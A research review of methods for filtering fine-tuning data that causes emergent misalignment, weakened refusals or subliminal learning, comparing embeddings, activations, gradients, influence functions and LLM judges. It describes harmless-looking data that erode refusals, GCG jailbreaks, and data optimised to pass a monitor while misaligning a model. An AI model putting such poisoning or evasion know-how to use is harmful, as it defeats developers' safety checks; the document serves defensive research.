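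Experiments on the responses suggest that a centroid of prompts misses information relevant to misalignment. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the probability of each token in the responses. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the tokens with the largest increases in the loss, misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. Excluding the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the tokens with the largest increases seemed to have more to do with how confidently the answers stated bad advice than with medical vocabulary.

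Li and colleagues also repeated their analysis with activations averaged over response tokens. Centroids computed this way would differ between good and bad answers, but every dataset in their main comparison misaligned the model, so they couldn't test whether bad answers lie closer to the test prompts than good ones.

### Overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, did compare misaligning datasets with controls. Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Write an activation vector as

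h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ is how active the feature is. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activations by Δh ≈ α d_insecure. The activity of another feature j then changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure).

The last dot product is the cosine similarity of the two directions. If a feature for toxic language has a similarity of 0.2 to the insecure-code feature, its activity increases by a fifth as much as that feature's, even though the training data contain no toxic language. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that such features are close together because they occur together in ordinary text, for instance when people on a forum swear about sloppy code.

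To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with each of insecure code, secure code, and toxic text. They then matched each code feature with its most similar toxic-text feature and averaged the similarities.

| Model | Similarity to toxic features: insecure code | Similarity to toxic features: secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
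|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

Insecure code is closer to toxic features than secure code is in all five models, and Gemma-2-2B shows the same pattern for bad health, career and legal advice. Filtering data requires this separation, which a centroid of prompts can't provide. But similarity is a poor predictor of how much misalignment will follow. Llama has the highest similarity but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Gemma-2-2B gave 56 misaligned answers after fine-tuning on secure code, despite that code's low similarity to toxic features.

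The method for finding the features may also have helped. The researchers followed each piece of code with an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure, so the features may reflect how the model classifies the code more than what it computes when trained on it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't move the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

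They filtered a mixture of secure and insecure code by removing the half whose activations were most similar to the toxic features, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. In Gemma-2-9B, the number fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

An LLM judge did about as well on the smaller model, with 59 misaligned answers. The difference of two answers is too small to rank the filters, though Minegishi and colleagues present it as a slight win for their method. The judge's instructions were also poorly suited to the task, since they covered violence, sexual content and criminal planning but excluded code that was "merely buggy or poorly written". Fine-tuning this model on secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers, so both filters may have done nearly as well as any filter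 could.

### Closeness to the original safety data

Loss of refusals may depend on a different distance, the one between the new data and the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They built their own safety-trained models because companies rarely publish their safety data.

They had 7,774 safety examples, each a harmful request with a safe response. For each planned fine-tuning task, they computed each safety example's average cosine similarity to the task's examples, using activations at the last token of the response. They then trained one model on the most similar safety examples and another on the least similar, included ordinary conversations in both training sets, and fine-tuned both models on the task. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests for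 Llama-2-7B.

| Fine-tuning task | 5,000 safety examples: most similar | 5,000: least similar | 1,000 safety examples: most similar | 1,000: least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless lists | 74.3 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 44.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 39.0 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 |

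Most of these gaps are small, and with 5,000 safety examples the gap for harmful answers is reversed. The scores come in steps of a third of a percentage point, which suggests there were 300 test requests. The difference between two models would then have a standard error of up to 4 points, not counting chance differences between training runs. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection also did worse on Alpaca (56.3%) than either of the chosen ones.

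The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, and the model with the most similar safety data was less safe in 31 of the 32 comparisons without an added defence. The average gap was 6.0 points, but in three of the four models, much of the gap existed before the final fine-tuning.

| Model | Average gap before fine-tuning on the task (points) | Average gap afterwards (points) |
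|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Averaged over the four models, the gap was already 4.5 points. The safety examples most similar to an ordinary task may be worse for teaching refusal, perhaps because they cover fewer kinds of harm. A cleaner test would be to take the model whose safety data resemble chat summaries and fine-tune it on a different task. If closeness is the cause, the model's disadvantage should disappear.

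The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity to the task. When Llama-2-7B had trained on all 7,774 safety examples before fine-tuning on Alpaca, 32.3% of its answers were unsafe, a smaller share than with either subset of 5,000.

Hsiung and colleagues also looked for damaging examples within harmless data without comparing them to harmful examples. They grouped the Alpaca examples into 20 clusters by their activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat and chose a cluster of requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from this cluster damaged the model's safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful ones. Fine-tuning on a cluster from another dataset, Dolly, did 16.3% more damage.

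A filter that relies on harmful references could therefore keep examples that are more damaging than the ones it removes. The researchers attribute the damage to the examples' similarity to each other, which may lead the model to overfit. However, they chose a cluster of lists after earlier work had found lists damaging. They would need to compare this cluster with equally tight clusters in other formats to separate the effect of similarity from that of the list format.

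### Would an outside encoder give the same results?

No one appears to have repeated any of these analyses with a separate text encoder. Askin and colleagues used one, but only to remove near-duplicate prompts from their data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) comes closer because it compares test questions with training questions by lexical similarity, which doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model's activations. The evidence that distance predicts misalignment therefore comes from activations and may not hold for text embeddings.

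Li and colleagues' distance between activations works when test prompts differ in meaning, which text encoders represent well. An encoder should easily place a request for medical advice closer to a request for life advice than to a half-finished Python program, so it could reproduce some of the correlation for the advice datasets. It would probably fail on paraphrases, as activation distance does, because their embeddings are nearly the same.

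The experiment would take little computing power, since Li and colleagues have published their data and fine-tuned models. A researcher would embed the training prompts and the 822 test prompts, then check whether distance in the encoder's space predicts the same harm scores, both for single prompts and among equally open-ended prompts. Even a strong correlation would only help a developer decide where to look for misbehaviour. The researcher would also have to embed the responses and include the matched controls to find out whether an encoder can identify the data that cause misbehaviour.

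## Do filters built on activations or gradients find what text embeddings miss?

A developer who has the model's weights can build a filter from its activations or gradients instead of text embeddings. The evidence that such filters work is fairly good for harmless data that weaken refusals, mixed for emergent misalignment, and weak for subliminal learning.

Two comparisons help show whether such a filter is worth using. One is to remove the same number of examples at random, which shows the effect of having less data. The other is to remove the examples that an LLM judge rates worst, which shows how well a filter can work by reading the text.

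### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

He and colleagues looked for the harmless-looking training examples that most weaken a model's refusals. Their first method, representation matching, compares activations at the end of each response. For each of ten harmful reference examples, it selects the training examples whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of the reference.

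Their second method uses gradients, computed on only the first ten tokens of the response because these usually show whether the model is refusing. If g(z) is the gradient for example z, scaled to length 1, the score is

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful references and g_safe is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A high score means that training on z pushes the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones.

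He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-scoring examples from two general instruction datasets, then measured how often it fully complied with 520 harmful requests. They didn't use these scores to remove data.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

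Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples in Alpaca did about as much damage.

The gradient score worked only when it included the safe answers. Without them, the 100 top-scoring Alpaca examples gave 46.6% and the 100 lowest-scoring gave 53.1%, both far above the result for random examples. This may be because examples at either extreme resemble each other, and Hsiung and colleagues found that sets of similar examples can be especially damaging. With the safe answers included, the lowest-scoring examples gave only 3.8%. A test of a filter should therefore check both that its highest-scoring examples are harmful and that its lowest-scoring ones are safe.

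Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. To test the list format, He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. Compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A text encoder would probably give each response nearly the same vector before and after this change.

Activations failed on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to the harmful references gave 18.3% compliance, while the 100 furthest away gave 47.3%, so a filter would have removed the safer examples. Gradients ranked the same dataset correctly, with 53.4% compliance for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100.

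### Movement towards compliance

Later activation-based methods try to isolate the part of the vector that matters for refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) first looks for the layers most sensitive to safety. According to *DataShield*, the method scales the activations of different layers and observes how the model's answers change on prompts that models tend to refuse too readily. It then ranks training examples by how closely their activations at those layers match unsafe references rather than safe ones.

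*DataShield* replaces the references with a single direction. Its researchers took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. The compliance direction is

v = (mean activation for compliant answers) − (mean activation for refusals).

After scaling v to length 1, they score each training example by

(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

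where h(y′) is the average activation over the training response and h(y) is the same for the response the model would have written itself. The subtraction matters because a response that the model would have given anyway has little to teach it. Generating a response for every prompt is slow, so in practice they replace h(y) with the activation at the prompt's last token.

They chose this direction because models fine-tuned on harmless data could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply. To test the filter, they removed the worst 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to one set of harmful requests.

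| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | He and colleagues' gradients | Layer-aware filter | Compliance direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 26.8 |

Filtering with the compliance direction prevents much of the damage, but the filtered models are still far less safe than the originals. This test also includes neither random removal nor an LLM judge. A separate experiment, which fine-tunes Llama-3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples, includes both. Models trained on the 1,000 examples that the safety classifier Llama Guard rated worst gave 82.5% harmful answers, compared with 66.8% for the 1,000 that Llama Guard rated safest. Ranking the examples by the compliance direction instead gave 91.0% and 2.0%. The direction therefore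 ranks this dataset much better than a classifier that reads the text.

Some baseline figures in *DataShield* look like copying errors. For example, one competing filter has exactly the same three scores for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly. The size of the method's lead is therefore uncertain.

Persona vectors extend this approach to other traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector for a trait such as "evil" as the average activation of responses that show the trait minus the average of responses that don't. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and also used them to screen data before training. Their score has the same form as the compliance score, but it replaces v with the persona vector and uses the model's own response written out in full.

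### A gradient filter for a million examples

Reddy and colleagues made gradients cheap enough to filter a whole fine-tuning dataset. At each layer, an example's gradient is a sum over tokens of products of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, multiplies both by fixed random matrices, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix. It then approximates this matrix by a single product uvᵀ, which takes only 64 numbers to store. The similarity of two examples is

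s(z, z′) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ · u′_ℓ)(v_ℓ · v′_ℓ),

which equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. The sum covers only the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early.

They applied this to Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples. They grouped their unsafe reference responses into clusters, scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster's centroid, and removed the highest-scoring 20% to produce SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned several models and attacked them with GCG, which appends a string of tokens optimised to make a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

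| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model, and the models mostly kept their abilities in maths, coding and general knowledge. It also did best, by a smaller margin, against a second attack that leads the model towards a harmful request over several turns. That attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 43.0% to 36.3% with SafeTulu, compared with 39.7% for the judge.

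The gradient score from He and colleagues barely helped. Reddy and colleagues point out that it uses only the first ten tokens of each response, whereas their own method uses the whole response. The two methods also differ in how they use the references, and the experiment doesn't test these differences separately.

The comparison with the LLM judge is less fair than it looks. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored each example from 0 to 5 for general safety, and the researchers broke ties at random. This filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven different subsets, including maths problems, code and tables. Nearly all of these examples probably received the same safe score, and the random tie-break then removed about 15.5% of them. If so, the judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 as less safe, and nearly three-quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

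The results from removing less data support this reading. With Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% with the judge filter and 35.0% with the gradient filter. At 10%, the rates were 35.0% and 33.7%, and both gaps are within the margin of error. Unlike the judge filter, the gradient filter continued to help up to 20%, but at 40% its rate rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering.

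Gradients may also partly reflect topic. The filter removed about 40% of each of two subsets of safety data, including a one-sentence refusal of a request for illegal material, even though training on refusals should make a model safer. The filter may have scored this refusal highly because the request resembles those in the unsafe references, a mistake a text embedding would probably make too.

### Separating insecure from secure code

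The code experiment by Reddy and colleagues most directly tests whether gradients detect what a text encoder would probably miss. They used 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They asked models already misaligned by insecure code open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and kept the clearly misaligned answers as references. They then scored each program by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the reference answers.

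| Model that computes the gradients | AUC before training on insecure code | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

An AUC of 0.865 is impressive because the references share no topic with the programs. Text embeddings would be very unlikely to place code with an unescaped dot in a web-address pattern near a remark about enslaving humans. A superficial difference between the two sets of programs is also unlikely to explain the result, because the original Mistral's gradients should have picked that up too.

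But a developer who filters data before training has only the original model, and its gradients did barely better than chance for Qwen and worse than chance for Mistral. Even those tests used reference answers from models already trained on the insecure code. The method could help a developer find the cause of misalignment after it appears, but these results give little reason to expect it to prevent misalignment.

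The signal also transfers poorly between models. The AUC fell only to 0.832 when the misaligned Mistral scored the programs against the misaligned Qwen's answers, but it was 0.247 when Qwen scored them against Mistral's. In the second case, the secure program received the higher score about three-quarters of the time.

### Which pieces of bad advice do the most harm

Influence functions go beyond the similarity of two gradients by estimating what would happen if an example had slightly more weight in training. If φ measures the behaviour of interest and ℓ(z) is the loss on example z, the estimated influence is

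I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, or leave H out and compare gradients directly.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applies both versions to Wang and colleagues' datasets. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, had a judge grade its answers to 44 questions, and used those grades to build φ. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%.

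Since all of this advice is bad, the experiment tests whether a score can rank harmful examples against each other. The safety classifier WildGuard did worse at this. Removing the advice it rated most harmful had no significant effect. The researchers also had an LLM judge grade each example for properties such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing data by these grades changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

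A developer would more often need to separate bad advice from good. In a mixture with equal amounts of both, WildGuard did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC, so it does not simply label all advice harmful. Filtering with WildGuard changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC.

Influence scores depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For most pairs of different models, scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and they sometimes correlated negatively on career and education advice. Filtering one model's data with another's scores still helped, but less than using the model's own scores. No fixed text embedding could reproduce all of these rankings, because they differ from model to model.

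Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared influence functions with persona vectors in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each mixing harmless examples with one kind of harmful example: bad medical advice, misaligned opinions, insecure code or flawed maths solutions. Persona vectors did better than ordinary influence functions when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. With flawed maths, a simple version of the persona-vector method that omits the model's own response sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

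Their own method did best in these tests. It replaces φ with the activation along the persona vector, so it estimates which examples would increase the trait rather than the probability of one harmful answer. Ordinary influence functions tended to select examples that shared incidental subjects with the answer. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, they selected data about legal terms and tax relief. So gradient methods can also select examples by topic instead of by trait, depending on what the developer compares the gradients with.

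The harmful signal may also be concentrated in a few tokens. Masud and Parvez found that 5% of response tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase in the probability their fine-tuned models assigned to the bad medical advice. Averaging activations over the whole response would dilute such a signal, as averaging can in text embeddings.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces misalignment further back, to pretraining text. The researchers found features in four open models that became stronger as the models became misaligned. They then searched a substitute for the models' pretraining data and linked these features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents caused emergent misalignment only after a language model had turned their content into questions and answers.

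This case is difficult for text embeddings. Each document shares a subject with the questions derived from it, so an encoder would probably place them fairly close together. The embeddings would also reflect the change from web page to conversation, but that change alone doesn't indicate harm. The researchers don't yet know whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing causes the effect.

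### When removing the likely causes changes little

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested several filtering methods on an easy problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, used each method to remove 6,000 examples, and retrained the model.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
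|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Influence functions, the most elaborate of these methods, barely did better than random removal. The judge was nearly perfect, but the ordinary conversations covered many subjects, so it could have succeeded just by recognising financial advice. A text-embedding filter given a few pieces of financial advice as references might have done very well for the same reason.

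The same methods mostly failed on a sample of 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's real fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples did no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

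The researchers suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings the persona out. Training on coding problems alone produced all seven behaviours except refusal. If they are right, no small set of examples is responsible, so better vectors would not solve the problem.

Filtering clearly changed only one behaviour, refusal, and probes and LLM judges worked best. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a related result in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 2 7B had started complying with some harmful requests during this stage, and removing the data that probes flagged significantly reduced that compliance. These results fit those of the compliance direction and SafeTulu, which also concern whether a model refuses.

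### Number sequences

Gradients should have their greatest advantage over text embeddings in subliminal learning, because a reader can find almost nothing in the text. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three favourite animals for each. They scored each number sequence by how closely its gradient matched the gradient for naming the animal, with and without the EK-FAC correction. They then trained student models on the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring part of the data.

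The results were inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 30% of sequences by EK-FAC score transmitted as much of the preference for dogs as the whole dataset, and students trained on the lowest-scoring sequences named dogs less often than the original model did. The separation was weaker for elephants. In OLMo 3 7B, scores for whole sequences were almost uninformative except for dogs. Plain gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of settings.

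Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences. The strongest method overall used "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 10% of the data. But finding them requires several comparable teachers with different preferences. The gradient methods also need a student that already has the preference and a developer who knows which animal to ask about.

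Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid the need to know the trait. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that one teacher has written datasets for several different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each dataset and records the weight changes Δ₁, …, Δₘ. If Δ̄ is their average and S is their covariance matrix, the estimated direction of the trait is

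û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

The idea is that the trait enters every weight change to about the same degree, while useful skills vary from task to task. Suppose the weight changes have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 along the trait's direction, and an average of 5 and a variance of 4 along some skill's direction (these numbers are invented). The average weight change then points mostly along the skill. If the changes along the two directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait.

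Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of colours and news summaries. In each test, they estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight change for the tenth. At a suitable strength, the subtraction removed the animal preference without reducing performance on the task. Exaggerating the direction instead of subtracting it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the hidden trait.

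STIFLE repairs the model's weights and doesn't identify bad examples, so it is an alternative to a data filter. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which makes the method's assumption of a consistent trait more likely to hold. The formula always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find.

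### Cost and prior knowledge

| Method | What the developer needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Reference texts | One pass through an encoder |
| Matching activations | About ten harmful examples | One pass through the model |
| Compliance direction | About 100 harmful requests, each answered and refused | One pass through the model |
| Persona vectors | A description of the trait | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or 142 if the model also writes its own responses |
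| Compressed gradients | Unsafe responses (43,469 for SafeTulu) | About an hour on eight H100 processors for 939,343 examples |
| Influence functions | A model that already shows the behaviour, with examples of it | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the cost of approximating H |
| LLM judge | A description of the harm | One reading per example |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | One fine-tuning run per dataset |

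The times for persona vectors and influence functions come from Kowal and colleagues, who ran them on the same data. The time for compressed gradients isn't comparable, because Reddy and colleagues computed them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

Text embeddings are probably the cheapest option, but the saving may not matter much. Rosser and Lee found that retraining models to check whether a filter had worked took more time and money than scoring the data. Among their scoring methods, the LLM judge cost the most, followed by influence functions.

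The need to know about the harm in advance may be the more serious limit. Every method in the table except STIFLE needs examples or a description of the harm. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* criticises moderation classifiers for covering only predefined categories of harm, and proposes comparing training data with a small set of unsafe examples instead. This makes it easier to add a new kind of harm, but only after someone has discovered it.

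### Comparisons with methods that use only the text

No published study appears to have tested a text-embedding filter against these methods on the same fine-tuning data. The experiments in *DataShield*, and those by Reddy and colleagues and by Rosser and Lee, include LLM judges or safety classifiers but no text encoder. Roh and colleagues used a sentence encoder to score harmless data, but for models that take speech as input. The small comparison described earlier, between a text encoder's nearest neighbours and those found by gradient, comes closest, but it didn't test a filter.

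Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work on tracing facts to training documents, in which BM25, a standard formula for matching words, rivalled or beat influence functions. Simple text methods can therefore be strong competitors, but the same work found that methods based on embeddings often did little more than match surface wording.

The keyword experiment by He and colleagues is more relevant to safety. They picked 100 maths examples from Alpaca by searching the instructions for words such as "Calculate" and "Convert". Training on these raised compliance with harmful requests to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples and 66.5% for those chosen by gradient. The keyword search therefore produced about four-fifths of the gradient method's increase over random selection. A text encoder could surely find maths problems too, but they searched for maths because their model-based methods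 had already pointed to it. Similarity to texts about illegal activities would probably not have led them there.

Some of the damage also carries over between models. He et al. used Llama-2-7B to choose examples that also weakened refusals in Llama 3 and Gemma more than random examples did, and Reddy et al. used gradients from a small Qwen model to make Llama and Olmo models safer. For data that weaken refusals, much of the effect seems to depend on properties of the text that affect many models. If so, a classifier trained on text embeddings, with scores from a gradient method as its labels, might learn to find these examples with much less compute.

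## How should an embedding-based filter be tested and used?

Existing data are enough to compare text-embedding filters directly with activation filters, gradient filters and LLM judges. Domingues and colleagues list 41 datasets that reportedly cause emergent misalignment, and 30 of them pair each bad response with a good response to the same prompt.

### A fair test

Paired data let a researcher stop topic from giving the answer away. For each question, a coin toss decides whether the good or the bad answer goes into the training set, so the prompts contain no information about which examples are harmful. The two kinds of answer should also have similar lengths. The rest of the test could go like this:

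1. Choose a share of bad answers that clearly misaligns the model when nobody filters the data.
2. Take the harmful references from some domains, such as health and law, and the training examples from others, such as finance and car maintenance.
3. Score the training examples with the embedding filter and remove as many as there are bad answers, so that a perfect filter could remove them all.
4. Make other versions of the training set by removing the same number of examples at random, with a keyword or topic rule, and with an LLM judge that reads each prompt and response. For one more version, use the true labels to remove exactly the bad answers.
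5. Fine-tune several models on each version, with several random seeds, and measure how they behave.

Holding out whole domains matters because a developer rarely has reference examples of the next kind of harmful data. Removing examples by their true labels shows the best result any filter could achieve. Without this comparison, a researcher can't tell whether two filters with similar results are both nearly perfect or both nearly useless.

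The filter must also be tested on models that the bad data can misalign. Across the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, the average increase in misbehaviour ranged from 0.565 of the possible maximum for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Any filter would look perfect on the Qwen model. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched, so the model may be less robust than it looks.

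Repeated runs are necessary because the differences between filters may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that a filter lowers the average rate by 5 points. With three runs per version, the difference has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3), or about 3.3 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per version, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

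A researcher should also train a classifier on the same embeddings, using labelled examples from the reference domains. The table lists the results that would count for or against embeddings.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The similarity filter clearly beats random removal and the topic rule on new domains | Distances between embeddings reflect something about harm besides topic |
| The similarity filter works only when the references come from the same domain | Distances reflect known kinds of harm, but the filter won't protect against new ones |
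| The classifier works and the similarity filter doesn't | The vectors contain the information, but distances give it too little weight |
| Only the LLM judge works | The encoder has probably lost the information, or the classifier had too few labels to find it |
| Removing every bad answer by its label barely changes behaviour | The experiment can't distinguish good filters from bad ones |

Measuring a filter's classification accuracy can't replace retraining a model on the filtered data, because the examples the filter misses may be enough to misalign the model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can be optimised to pass a monitor and still misalign a model, so success on ordinary data wouldn't show that a filter can withstand a deliberate attack.

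### When harmful examples are rare

A test needs many harmful examples, but real training data may contain very few. Suppose 1% of 100,000 examples are harmful, and a filter catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Kept | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |

Only about 7.5% of the removed examples are harmful. In general, if π is the harmful share of the data, t the fraction of harmful examples that the filter catches and f the fraction of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the harmful share of what it removes is

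πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The same filter would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, where 89% of its removals would be correct. It is also a fairly strong filter, with an AUC of about 0.93 if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. For half of its removals to be correct on the data where harmful examples are rarer, it could wrongly flag only 0.8% of the harmless examples.

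A developer might not notice the loss of 9,900 harmless examples if they were spread evenly over the dataset. But an embedding filter tends to remove whole topics, so the 9,900 could include nearly all of the examples about medication.

It would also be hard to tell whether the filter had helped. The harmful share falls from 1% to 0.22%, but even 1% is below the shares that caused visible misalignment in the mixture experiments described earlier. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data might therefore behave identically on standard tests. Reading a sample of the remaining data wouldn't answer the question either. A random 1,000 of the 89,300 remaining examples would contain about two harmful ones on average, and none about 11% of the time.

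### Why misalignment is hard to measure

Most studies summarise misalignment as a single rate, often measured with the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to find out what this rate misses. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It excludes items from the domain of the training data and compares each fine-tuned model with the original.

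Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviours, so it is a reasonable measure of overall severity. It is much less informative about which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on one set of flawed maths solutions had an average rate of 0.00, even though their deception score rose by 0.31.

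A filter could therefore lower the overall misalignment rate by removing openly hostile data while leaving in the examples that train the model to deceive. A fair test should include a separate rate for each behaviour.

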